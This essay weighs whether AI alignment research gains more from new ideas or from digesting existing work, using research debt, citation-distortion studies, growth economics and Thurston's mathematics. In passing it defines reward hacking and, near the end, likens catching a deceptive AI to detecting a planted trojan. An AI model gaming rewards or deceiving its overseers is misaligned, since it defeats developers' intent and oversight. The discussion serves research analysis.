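# Does AI alignment need new ideas more than it needs to digest the ones it has?

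## What is the dispute about?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Part of it is experimental work on existing models, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions without flattering the user, or looking inside a model to find out how it reached an answer. Another part is conceptual work on definitions, arguments and theory, such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or how a person could check the work of a system that knows more than any person does. Researchers still disagree about which questions matter, which methods count and what a solution would look like. They often call a field in this condition pre-paradigmatic.

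They also disagree about how to spend their time. Some think that alignment researchers have produced more ideas than they have understood, so an hour spent explaining, checking or connecting earlier work does more good than an hour spent on something new. Others think that much of the earlier work is mistaken, out of date or irrelevant, and that explaining it passes on errors and takes time away from unsolved problems.

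### Where alignment research appears

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, call the term "alignment" broad and often contested. One reader replied that much of the work they hoped to publish concerned safety more generally, such as research on AI systems that would be harmless without sharing human values. The dispute also covers that work, so the broad sense of the term is more useful here.

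No single journal or conference holds this literature. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum (a website where alignment researchers publish arguments and results) and a year of Twitter. They compiled a structured list of about 800 links and spent roughly two hours on each. They say that the list is still too long to read, and that they mostly missed early-stage work that nobody has yet put into a clear form. They also left out private documents and chat servers. Some of the important material is in places where an academic would not think to look. Arb Research point out that OpenAI's system cards, the reports released with each new model, run to about 60 pages and contain a large part of the company's public safety work.

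Review is just as uneven. MacKinlay and Riedel, founders of the new peer-reviewed Alignment Journal, say that traditional journals are slow and that their reviewers often do not know the alignment literature. In their view, machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and rush their reviewers, while workshops filter weakly. Preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts come out quickly, and a few attract deep scrutiny, but they say experts seldom review any but the most popular work. The founders have an obvious reason to be hard on the alternatives, but their complaint about forums is difficult to dispute, since nobody there has a duty to review anything.

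### Distillation, digestion and research debt

Distillation means reworking existing research so that others can understand it, judge it and build on it. Examples include a textbook chapter, a diagram that replaces a page of notation, and a post that explains what a theorem is for. Despite the name, the result is not always shorter, since a good explanation of a terse proof is usually longer than the proof. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for training a small model to imitate a large one, which is unrelated.

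Much of the vocabulary comes from Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, an essay about research in general that takes mathematics as its main example. Research debt is their name for the explaining and clarifying that a field has left undone. They modelled it on the programmer's "technical debt", the later cost of software that somebody wrote in a hurry. It comes in four forms:

- Poor exposition: no good explanation of an important idea exists, so every reader has to struggle through alone.
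- Undigested ideas: an idea stays in its first rough form, without the analogies and language that would make it easy.
- Bad abstractions and notation: researchers keep the first formalism that anybody developed, even when it is a poor one.
- Noise: so many papers compete for attention, most of them hard to read, that nobody can easily filter them.

Olah and Carter think experts feel the debt mainly as noise. They also give a formula for how the effort researchers need to understand each other grows with their number. Their most consequential claim is that a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot hand the job to less able people. They argue this from experience and offer no measurements.

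Digestion is the process by which a field's researchers understand, test and connect ideas, and then keep or discard them. Distillation is one part of it. Others include repeating an experiment, finding a counterexample to a claimed guarantee, and noticing that two groups have proved the same thing under different names. These other parts don't have to produce a more readable text. For example, Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's output for 2025 includes a report by Lewis Smith and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for breaking a model's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret. According to its title, the report covers negative results on practical tasks and a decision to give the technique lower priority. This counts as digestion because the team tested a method, found that it fell short and said so publicly.

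Much of the digestion of ideas stays private. Olah and Carter observe that individual researchers often have a much more developed version of an idea than any they have published, partly because journals tend not to want it. The published record can therefore be more confused than the researchers themselves, which leaves newcomers worse off than insiders.

Journals may be changing a little. By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had begun inviting selected authors to submit papers, with open submissions planned for October. Its editors accept synthesis of earlier work that is not strictly new and ask for refutations of published results, but they reject surveys that lack deep synthesis. When the organisers first announced the journal, one of them said they had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments.

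### The two positions

The argument for digestion is that a research result helps other people only if they can find it, follow it and trust it. If alignment's results are scattered across hundreds of places and unevenly reviewed, researchers will repeat one another's work, and mistakes will survive because too few people understand a claim well enough to refute it. In those conditions, a new idea mostly becomes one more that hardly anyone can use. *The benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the discussion site of a philanthropic movement that has brought many people into alignment), adds that clear explanations lower the entry requirements for newcomers, so they are ready to do research sooner. People can accept the argument for digestion without admiring the existing literature, as long as they believe that it contains some good ideas and that picking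 them out requires understanding them.

The argument for new ideas starts from the problems that remain unsolved. In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, Nate Soares goes through current research proposals and explains why he thinks the hardest part of the problem is neglected. He calls that part the "sharp left turn", the point at which a system becomes broadly capable and its alignment does not generalise as well as its abilities, so that properties its developers relied on are likely to break. If Soares is right, even a perfect explanation of those proposals would not help with the hard part, except for the few he thinks have some promise. Readers who learn a mistaken idea from a clear account may also build on it, and the people able to write that account may be the ones who could have found something better.

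A milder version of this position is that earlier researchers may have reasoned well about the AI systems they had, or expected to have, but those systems then changed.

A researcher can agree with parts of both sides. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for more people to explain other researchers' mathematics. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he dismissed most of the field's work as effort on problems that people choose because they are easy. These views are consistent if the work he wants explained belongs to the small part of the field that he still values.

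### Three questions in one dispute

Both positions combine answers to three separate questions. One is how much of the earlier work is sound. Work can be unsound in several ways. A proof may contain a mistake. An experiment's findings may be correct for a 2022 model but not apply to later ones. Or an argument may be correct but address a problem that won't determine whether advanced AI is safe, which is Soares and Wentworth's complaint. A careful explainer can correct the mistake and say when the experiment was done, but can't make an irrelevant argument relevant. To identify work that will go stale, the editors of the Alignment Journal ask whether a paper's main claim would still be significant if every specific model, dataset and benchmark were removed. They also judge correctness separately from insight and value, so a paper with no errors can still fail.

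Explaining an unsound idea can expose its errors or spread them. An explainer has to supply examples and fill in steps that the original skipped, and errors may come to light in the process. A clear statement is also easier to criticize than a murky one. But fluent prose can hide a gap in the argument, and readers who trust the explainer may repeat the claim without checking it. If enough of them do, the result is an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because people see others hold it and nobody goes back to the evidence.

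People who agree that most alignment writing is wrong can still disagree about what to do with it. Those who think explanations mostly repeat errors will want to leave a bad literature alone, while those who think explanations mostly expose errors will say that the worse the literature is, the more it needs explaining.

Explaining takes time away from discovery only if the explainer would otherwise have been discovering something. A student who writes up a paper in order to learn the subject gives up very little new research. A leading theorist who stops for two months to write a tutorial may give up a lot, though the tutorial may also lead to a new result. Olah and Carter's claim about skill weakens their own side's case here, because if only first-rate researchers can distil well, distillation takes up the time of the people whose research time is most valuable.

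Some rough bookkeeping shows how the answers combine. Let *s* be the share of earlier work that is sound. Let *b* be the benefit of an hour spent explaining sound work, and *e* the effect of an hour spent explaining unsound work, which is negative if explanations spread errors and positive if they expose them. Let *n* be the value of an hour of new research, and *r* the probability that the explainer would otherwise have spent the hour on it. Explaining is the better use of the hour when

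*s·b* + (1 − *s*)·*e* > *r·n*

With the invented values *s* = 0.3, *b* = 10, *n* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.5. If *e* is −2, the left-hand side is 1.6, so the hour should go to new research. If *e* is +2, the left-hand side is 4.4, so the hour should go to explaining, although the share of sound work is the same. If *e* is −2 but the explainer has only a one-in-five chance of doing new research, the right-hand side falls to 1 and the hour should again go to explaining.

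Real values would be much harder to get, and the formula is crude. It wrongly assumes that explainers pick their material at random. Someone with good judgement about what to explain works with a much higher *s* than the average for the whole literature. The average therefore matters less than the argument over it might suggest, at least when people with good judgement choose the material.

### Bottlenecks and marginal value

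The benefit *b* also changes, depending on how much explaining people have already done. Marginal value is the good that one more unit of effort does, given the effort already spent. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress, so that adding more of the others helps little. People often confuse the two, and the example of a bakery shows the difference.

Suppose a bakery has three bakers, who can each shape 20 loaves an hour, and one oven, which can bake 40. The bakers can shape 60 loaves an hour, but the bakery can produce only 40, so the oven is the bottleneck and the marginal value of a fourth baker is zero. A second oven would raise output to 60, so its marginal value is 20 loaves an hour. The bakers would then be the bottleneck, and a third oven would add nothing.

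If customers want 200 loaves an hour, the bakery is short of both ovens and bakers, even though at any given moment only an extra oven or only an extra baker would raise output. In a real kitchen, though, a spare baker can load the oven faster and get a few more loaves out of it, so an extra oven and an extra baker would both help, and the owner has to ask which would help more.

Explaining old work sometimes produces a new idea, and a good new idea can make ten old papers easy to understand, or unnecessary. A field can lack both new ideas and an understanding of the ones it has, in which case more of either will help. Different branches of a field may also have different needs. A line of work with hundreds of papers may mainly need sorting, while a problem on which nobody has made progress leaves little to sort.

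Calling something the bottleneck is a strong claim, since it implies that more of anything else would do little good. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes one such claim, that alignment research is short mainly of capability and will speed up as AI systems improve. Someone who wants more distillation has to show only that another hour of explaining existing work would do more good than an hour of whatever it displaces. That becomes harder to show as more people take up distillation, because the first few can take the most valuable material and later ones have to work with what remains. Olah and Carter wrote in 2017 that almost nobody was filling the role, which is when another distiller would be worth most. Their argument has weakened with every good distiller who has started work since.

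## When does any science gain more from digestion than from new ideas?

Other sciences also have to choose between seeking new ideas and digesting the ones they have, and economists, doctors and mathematicians have studied or experienced the results. The simplest case concerns the time researchers spend reading one another's work.

### The cost of understanding each other

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter imagine *N* researchers who all want to understand one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas and *b* hours understanding each of the others, so the cost to each person is

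*a* + *b*(*N* − 1)

In a large group of *N* people, the total effort of sharing an idea is roughly *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining it and *b* is the effort each reader spends understanding it. A researcher who takes more trouble over an explanation raises *a* and lowers *b* for everyone who reads it.

Suppose researchers spend 10 hours explaining a piece of work, and each colleague then needs 2 hours to understand it. If they spent 40 hours explaining it, each colleague would need only 1. The extra 30 hours save time overall only if more than 30 colleagues read the work. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why careful explanation is more useful in a larger field.

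| Researchers in the field | Hours each, quick explanations | Hours each, careful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 50 | 60 |
| 31 | 70 | 70 |
| 101 | 210 | 140 |

Suppose a careful writer spends 30 extra hours on a paper and saves each reader one hour, so the effort breaks even at 30 readers. If everyone in a field writes one such paper and reads all the others, each person loses 10 hours in a field of 21 people and saves 70 in a field of 101.

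Olah and Carter add that when a field grows too large for its members to follow one another, people specialise as a defence. If each researcher in the example can spare 210 hours, the quick explainers can all follow one another in a field of up to 101 people, and the careful ones in a field of up to 171. But a researcher in the field of 101 who alone decides to write carefully loses 30 hours, saves colleagues 100 hours in total and gets none of it back. Everybody could therefore prefer that all write carefully, yet nobody starts. This fits Olah and Carter's impression that good researchers neglect distillation mainly because it isn't worth their while to take energy away from getting results.

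The formula is only a sketch. No one reads everyone's work, and some readers need much longer than others with the same text. Most seriously, the formula leaves out whether the ideas are true, so an hour spent understanding a mistake counts the same as an hour spent understanding a discovery.

### When reviews spread a weak claim

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed for every English-language paper that discussed the claim and found 242. He then classified their 675 citations about it as supportive, neutral or critical.

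Ten of the papers mattered most because they reported original data on patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six contradicted or weakened the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical papers, and other researchers mostly didn't cite them.

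Review articles caused much of the distortion. Greenberg counted the chains of citations between papers and found that 63% ran through a single review. Four reviews by one research group accounted for 95%, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. None of these reviews contained data on the claim. Later authors also cited some tentative statements as established fact, including one group's suggestion that β amyloid might build up early in the disease. Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found similar distortions in eight.

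Summarising a literature is therefore not always safe, even in a review article, the most familiar form of distillation. But reading the existing papers would have corrected the claim at least as fast as any new idea, because the contrary data had been in print for about 12 years. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors cited critical papers alongside supportive ones, five of the six neglected papers gained the same standing as the favoured ones. His study supports digestion in the wide sense, but it also shows the risk of distillation by people who don't check the sources.

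Writing a review can also make a researcher check for evidence they have overlooked. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes giving talks in which she cited three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. She left out a study with very different results, although she knew about it and had worked with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she wrote a review of the area. She then went back to the study and found a plausible explanation for the difference.

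Greenberg studied one claim, and he tested whether researchers believed it for good reasons, not whether it was true. His study can't show how often citation distortion happens elsewhere. Later writers have been less careful. *Micropublications*, a paper on recording the evidence behind scientific claims, cites him as having shown that citation distortion is a common problem. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, summarised his paper within ten days of publication and wrongly described the damaged muscles as those of Alzheimer's patients.

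### Combining ideas that already exist

Even when all the ideas in a field are sound, researchers may have more of them than they can use. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties to get a better one. A stock of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the stock from 100 to 200 ideas roughly quadruples the pairs to try, from 4,950 to 19,900.

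Suppose researchers have time to try 500 pairs of ideas a year. Trying every pair from 100 ideas would take them about 10 years, and from 200 ideas about 40, but they would make discoveries at the same rate in both cases. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable form. With only 10 ideas, though, there are 45 pairs, which the same researchers could try in about a month before needing new ideas. They stay short of ideas until they have about 32, which make roughly a year's worth of pairs. The shift from too few ideas to more than they can try can be abrupt. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that works through a similar process, shows the number of ideas growing at an ordinary-looking rate for five periods and exploding in the sixth.

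The model assumes that new ideas come only from pairs of old ones, that any pair might be worth something, and that researchers have to spend effort on a pair to find out. It also assumes that the existing ideas are fit to combine. If only half of the 200 ideas are sound, 4,950 of the 19,900 pairs join two sound ideas, and about three-quarters of the work on pairs is wasted. Checking the 200 ideas individually would rule out almost 15,000 pairs. In practice, researchers don't try pairs at random, and good researchers will avoid many of the bad combinations without testing anything.

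Another economist, Charles Jones, objects in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that Weitzman's limit on processing makes the huge number of combinations almost irrelevant. Once researchers have more pairs than they can handle, extra pairs don't affect how fast the economy grows. In Jones's model, researchers evaluate ever more combinations, most of them mediocre, and growth comes from the occasional one that beats the best so far. If he is right, a field doesn't have to work through most of its ideas, as long as it keeps finding better ones. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, still treats it as an open question whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas or keeps progress going.

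It is also unclear which side of the alignment dispute Weitzman's argument supports. His "processing" includes trying out a combination to see whether it works, which most people would call research, so a field could be short of processing even if it had plenty of good textbooks.

In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of medical papers whose authors hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold, tend to have thicker blood than normal and platelets that clump together more easily. The other reported that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Without running an experiment, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people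 with Raynaud's. In 1989 a small double-blind trial found that it delayed the reaction to cold in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in the others.

Swanson's result supports digestion, because he got a testable medical hypothesis by reading. The hypothesis was also a new idea, so connecting old work and having new ideas can be the same activity. But we can't infer much from one success about how often the method works, because pairs of literatures that yield nothing useful don't become famous. Researchers who later wrote software to find such connections often tested it by checking whether it could rediscover Swanson's own examples, which is weak evidence that it would find anything else.

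### Reaching the frontier and being noticed there

Researchers have to learn ideas before they can combine them, and this may take longer as knowledge grows. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, called this an increasing educational burden on each generation of innovators. They can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower area and working in teams. He looked for both responses in US patents issued from 1975 to 1999, for which his data named the inventors.

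Average team size rose from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and the age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation among people who invented alone, and found that they became less likely to switch technological fields from one patent to the next. Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) reproduces the abstract of a related study, in which Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century.

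To compare fields, Jones estimated the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it led back to through chains of citation. In fields with deeper knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but people made their first invention at about the same age as in shallower fields. He explains the similar ages with a model in which people choose their careers. People would avoid a field that demanded much longer training for the same income, so inventors in deep fields learn a narrower part of the field instead.

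This evidence has gaps. Jones could match only 56,281 of 224,152 inventors to a birth date. He says they are not a random sample, although correcting for observable differences had little effect. Teams might have grown partly because equipment became more expensive, and first inventions might come later because people wait longer for a permanent job. If his explanation is correct, digestion should become more valuable as a field ages, because a good textbook shortens training, but he did not measure whether better explanations do that. A new idea that replaces older work would also shorten training.

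Someone who reaches the frontier and finds something new still has to get other people to read it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, think this becomes harder as a field grows. They analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, across 241 Web of Science subjects. The ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger subjects. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000, where 1 would mean no change.

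They also measured disruption, scoring a paper above zero when later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. They estimate that 49% of papers score above zero when a subject has 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually reaches the most-cited 0.1% typically takes about nine years to get there, as people gradually discover it. In the largest fields it takes less than a year, and a paper that doesn't catch on immediately seldom gets another chance.

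Chu and Evans give two reasons why this might happen. Readers with too many papers to read judge each new one by how it relates to work they already know, so authors learn to present their work as a development of something famous. When many new ideas appear at once, they also compete for attention, and none gets enough to spread through the whole field.

Both sides of the alignment dispute can use these findings. Someone who favours digestion can say that another paper does little good when nobody has time to consider it properly, so effort should go into reading and sorting. Someone who favours new ideas can say that researchers are stuck on an old canon, and that distillers who keep explaining the famous papers will make this worse. I would put most weight on what distillers choose to explain, which Chu and Evans did not examine. A clear account of a neglected paper gives it attention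 it would otherwise lack, while a tenth introduction to a famous one only adds to the attention it already gets. Chu and Evans's remedies also suit both sides. They want prestigious journals to give more space to work that departs from the canon, and universities to reward fewer, deeper papers.

The causal claim is uncertain because Chu and Evans can't rule out other explanations, most obviously that fields grow and settle down at the same time. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they find that ten times as many papers raises the correlation between one year's ranking and the next by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Field size still matters after they control for time. Individual researchers also cite the most famous papers slightly more often when their field is larger, so the pattern doesn't come only from a new generation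 with different habits.

A fixed list of famous papers doesn't prove that a field has stopped advancing, either. The most-cited article in molecular biology, which describes a method for measuring quantities of protein, has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that the field has hardly been stagnant. The disruption measure has a related weakness. When authors cite more papers, they are more likely to cite a paper together with its sources, which lowers that paper's score even if nobody's ideas have changed. A blogger who discussed the study in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) found the argument plausible, but thought that tools a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, still spread quickly, while new theories have a much harder time.

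### Letting other people in

The geometer William Thurston thought he had once driven mathematicians out of a field by explaining his work badly. *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1993) describes his early research on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved several dramatic theorems in quick succession. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others not to enter it, because they thought he would soon leave little to prove.

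Thurston thought the subfield still had interesting questions, and he gives two other reasons for the exodus. First, his papers were written in a formidable style that left out the background, and people in such a young subfield did not share a standard education, so students found the key proofs too hard to learn. Second, other mathematicians wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have something left to prove, whereas he had thought they wanted answers. He believed that by 1993 few people understood anything close to what had been the state of the art when he was working on it.

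Thurston behaved differently when he turned to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space from close up. He conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure and proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. Then he spent most of his effort on the background a reader would need. He sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many replied that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. The value of *b* in Olah and Carter's formula therefore differed by a factor of 30 between the two audiences.

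Thurston deliberately delayed publishing theorems he could already prove, which left other people room to earn credit. Many mathematicians came to understand the subject well, and some found their own proofs of his theorem. His account strongly supports digestion, because this shared understanding did more for mathematics than a result nobody else could follow. But the later proof of the full conjecture supports the case for new ideas. In 1993 Thurston thought it unlikely that anybody would prove the conjecture by extending his own proof. Grigori Perelman proved it in papers he released in 2002 and 2003 (*Rereading Thurston*, 2017), using Ricci flow, a technique that Richard Hamilton had developed in a different branch of geometry.

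This is one man's recollection of two quite different subjects. He was also much better known by the time he worked on manifolds, which must have helped to fill the seminars. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Legacy of William Thurston (1946-2012)* confirms that mathematicians steered their students away from foliations, but the reason it gives is that he seemed to be proving every possible theorem, and it doesn't mention his prose. *As Thurston Says*, a paper on the use of his essay in education and philosophy, warns against drawing general conclusions from what famous mathematicians say, because mathematicians' opinions about their own practice vary and change.

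Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked at a larger number of cases in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the subfields of eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

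This supports the case for new ideas, since the outsiders had valuable contributions to make but held back while the established group was intact. Azoulay and his colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. More often, outsiders seemed reluctant to enter an area where a close group already agreed on the important questions and methods. Thurston's explanation of foliations partly fits this, because difficult papers and private background knowledge also keep people out. An explainer outside the group might lower those barriers, but one who treats the group's assumptions as settled might raise them. The study covers only the life sciences, and citations are an imperfect measure of whether a field took a better direction.

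### Where alignment differs

Alignment is a small field by these standards. Arb Research's list for 2025 has about 800 links, while the smallest fields in Chu and Evans's estimates publish about 1,000 papers a year. In fields of that size, the most-cited papers still change often and about half of new papers are disruptive. The comparison is rough, because the list is a selection and includes material that no citation index covers. Alignment researchers also have to follow machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, so they may suffer from crowding in that larger field.

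Each explanation also helps fewer readers in a small field. With the invented numbers above, careful writing was not worth the effort in a field of 21. But newcomers and researchers from neighbouring subjects read explanations too, so a field that expects to grow should count some of its future members as readers. A small field may also have only a few people writing introductions, and then one group's reviews can shape what everyone else believes, as happened with inclusion body myositis.

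Alignment is also a young field, and Chu and Evans say that new fields may explore several directions before they settle on a productive canon. In Weitzman's model, a field with very few ideas needs more of them before processing becomes the limit, but it isn't obvious that a field with 800 new items in a year is in that position. Jones's burden of knowledge should be lighter where there is less history to learn, but alignment borrows from computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and few newcomers have studied all three. Of the cases here, Thurston's foliations look most like alignment, as a young subject with no standard background and some important work in a form that outsiders find very hard to follow. That comparison favours digestion, but one episode in mathematics is weak evidence. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* describes the best way to grow a new field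 as still unclear.

Alignment's subject matter also changes faster than that of mathematics. Thurston's theorems about foliations are still true, so a better explanation of them would still find readers. Findings about a particular AI model may not last, so an explanation that takes 30 extra hours to write and saves each reader one hour has to reach 30 readers before the finding goes out of date to make up for the extra time.

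## Why think undigested work is what holds alignment back?

Alignment researchers who want more digestion mostly point to problems in their own field. They complain that results reach other people late, that newcomers can't build on them, that researchers repeat what neighbouring fields already know, and that the people who decide whether to release an AI system don't understand its worst problems. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

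### Results that arrive late

In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth says that many technical alignment researchers write up their work badly, and that those who write well still take a long time to do it. He gives an example from his own work on abstractions, which are summaries of a system that leave out most of its detail. He had roughly worked out the mathematics linking two ideas of what a good summary keeps, which are information that many parts of the system repeat and information in one part that bears on distant parts. The temperature of a room fits both, since a thermometer in any corner will show it and a reading in one corner tells you about the rest. His post explaining the mathematics came out about two months later. He didn't think it was especially good, and he still hadn't written one explaining why the result was interesting.

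Wentworth proposed two jobs. An independent distiller reads other people's published work, explains what it is for, thinks of new examples and finds the main intuition behind the argument. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, which gives the researchers more time for research and may supply them with useful examples. Mark Xu had done this with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, probably as a way into doing research himself.

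Wentworth thought that independent distillers were scarce because few people can invent examples and find the intuitive story in someone else's mathematics. For adjunct distillers, the harder step was finding a researcher to work with. Around the same time, another group began planning a distillation course, which they later presented in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*. The LessWrong post *How to get people to produce more great exposition?* suggests that nobody really knows how to produce great explanations, and concludes that distillation is an easy place to make progress because it is unusually easy to find out whether an explanation works. That is a better reason to study explanation than to recruit many distillers at once, because it is hard to hire for a skill that nobody knows how to teach.

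If late explanations hold the field back, results should wait a long time between discovery and publication, and other researchers should start using them once somebody explains them clearly. Wentworth gives one example of such a delay, two months for some mathematics that was unlikely to go out of date, but no evidence that clear explanations lead more researchers to use a result. Counting a paper's citations before and after someone explains it could provide some. But people probably choose to explain papers that are already attracting interest, so a fair test would need similar papers that nobody explained.

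Some results don't reach the field at all because researchers keep them private. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that, until mid-2023, one group of alignment-minded researchers shared most findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely in academic venues. Some members of the alignment community advised against publishing, in case the results helped somebody build dangerous systems. An independent distiller can't explain work that nobody will show them, and an adjunct who has seen it may have to keep it secret. More writers would do little to shorten this part of the delay, which researchers chose deliberately.

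### Newcomers who cannot find a way in

In a 2025 online post, Roman Malov compared alignment with physics, where textbooks condense four hundred years of work so that students can learn it much faster. He argued that new research is valuable at first, but that its useful part soon enters the general theory, and learning the theory is then a better use of time. He asked why anyone not yet at the frontier should follow new papers when they could wait for a good overview. He saw little of this condensing in alignment and wanted more work to unify earlier research, though he acknowledged that he might not have looked hard enough.

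One person replied that introductions already exist, such as the AI Safety Atlas, the BlueDot courses and AIsafety.info. They thought alignment differed from physics because its questions change slowly while the systems it studies change fast. They compared an alignment researcher to a biologist who has moved to a place where evolution runs a thousand times faster. Some insights soon go stale, and it is hard to know in advance which ones. Researchers therefore follow the frontier partly to find out whether their work still matters, and a textbook that comes out two years later can't help them do that.

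Another person was surprised by the complaint, because they had expected distillation to be scarcer in physics than in alignment, and asked what Malov wanted explained. He named recent results on reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and said he wanted to know which kinds of model do it and when. If the answer is scattered across existing papers, a careful reader could put it together. Otherwise, Malov was asking for new experiments or a new theory, and his example supports the other side of the dispute.

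Malov also doubted that one theory could cover every approach to alignment, and thought it might be more useful to look at where pairs of research agendas overlap. Someone would still have to guess which pairs are worth comparing.

If Malov is right, people who learn from good introductions should do useful research sooner, and specialists should borrow more from one another once someone has connected their work. Course organisers could test the first prediction by comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones. Neither Malov nor the people who answered him cited such a comparison.

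There is a little evidence on whether alignment's sub-areas borrow each other's methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, done to prepare for a larger study of at least 30. Among other things, the researchers looked for worst-case evaluation, which means testing a system under the conditions most likely to make it fail. They found it in none of the papers on training with human feedback or on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. They conclude that a few sub-communities do nearly all worst-case evaluation. But the pilot had only two or three papers from each of four sub-areas, and one person classified them all. It also can't show whether the other sub-areas had never heard of the practice or had considered it and found it didn't suit them.

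A good introduction can also leave newcomers unaware of earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing on the inner workings of such models since at least 2016. Someone who learned the subject from those guides could start work quickly but would be likely to rediscover what was already known.

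### Repeating what the neighbours know

In 2023, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote that researchers who study interpretability for safety had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. He made the accusation in *EIS V*, the fifth of twelve posts in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. The sequence, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), argues that interpretability research has produced too few tools that help with real problems. Casper described the safety researchers as a small, closely connected group, and said he had often heard members advise their juniors to start projects and not spend much time reading. He and his colleagues had written a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections. Only one covered the group's favourite topic, circuits, which concerns how a few components of a network work together on a task, and only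 four relied significantly on the group's research.

His best example is polysemanticity, the safety researchers' term for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They used "superposition" for the way a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Casper says machine-learning researchers had studied much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement". In 2016 another group used both "polysemous" and "superposition" for the way a language model represents words with several meanings, and a 1989 paper described a similar idea as "distributed coding". In 2022 safety researchers tried to make neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already used a form of this competition.

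Some of Casper's other examples are weaker. He compared the search for circuits with program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from examples or a description of what it should do. Textbooks in that field already explain why the problem is so hard. One commenter agreed that safety researchers might benefit from reading them but thought that calling the researchers' work a reinvention was far too strong.

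Casper also argued that catching a deceptive AI is almost the same technical problem as finding a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to be triggered by a particular cue. Another commenter objected that deception is much fuzzier, since it depends on how a system reasons and may not change its behaviour much. A third thought that reframing old work was valuable in itself. Olah and Carter would partly agree, because they count bad notation and abstractions as research debt, and fixing those requires renaming things.

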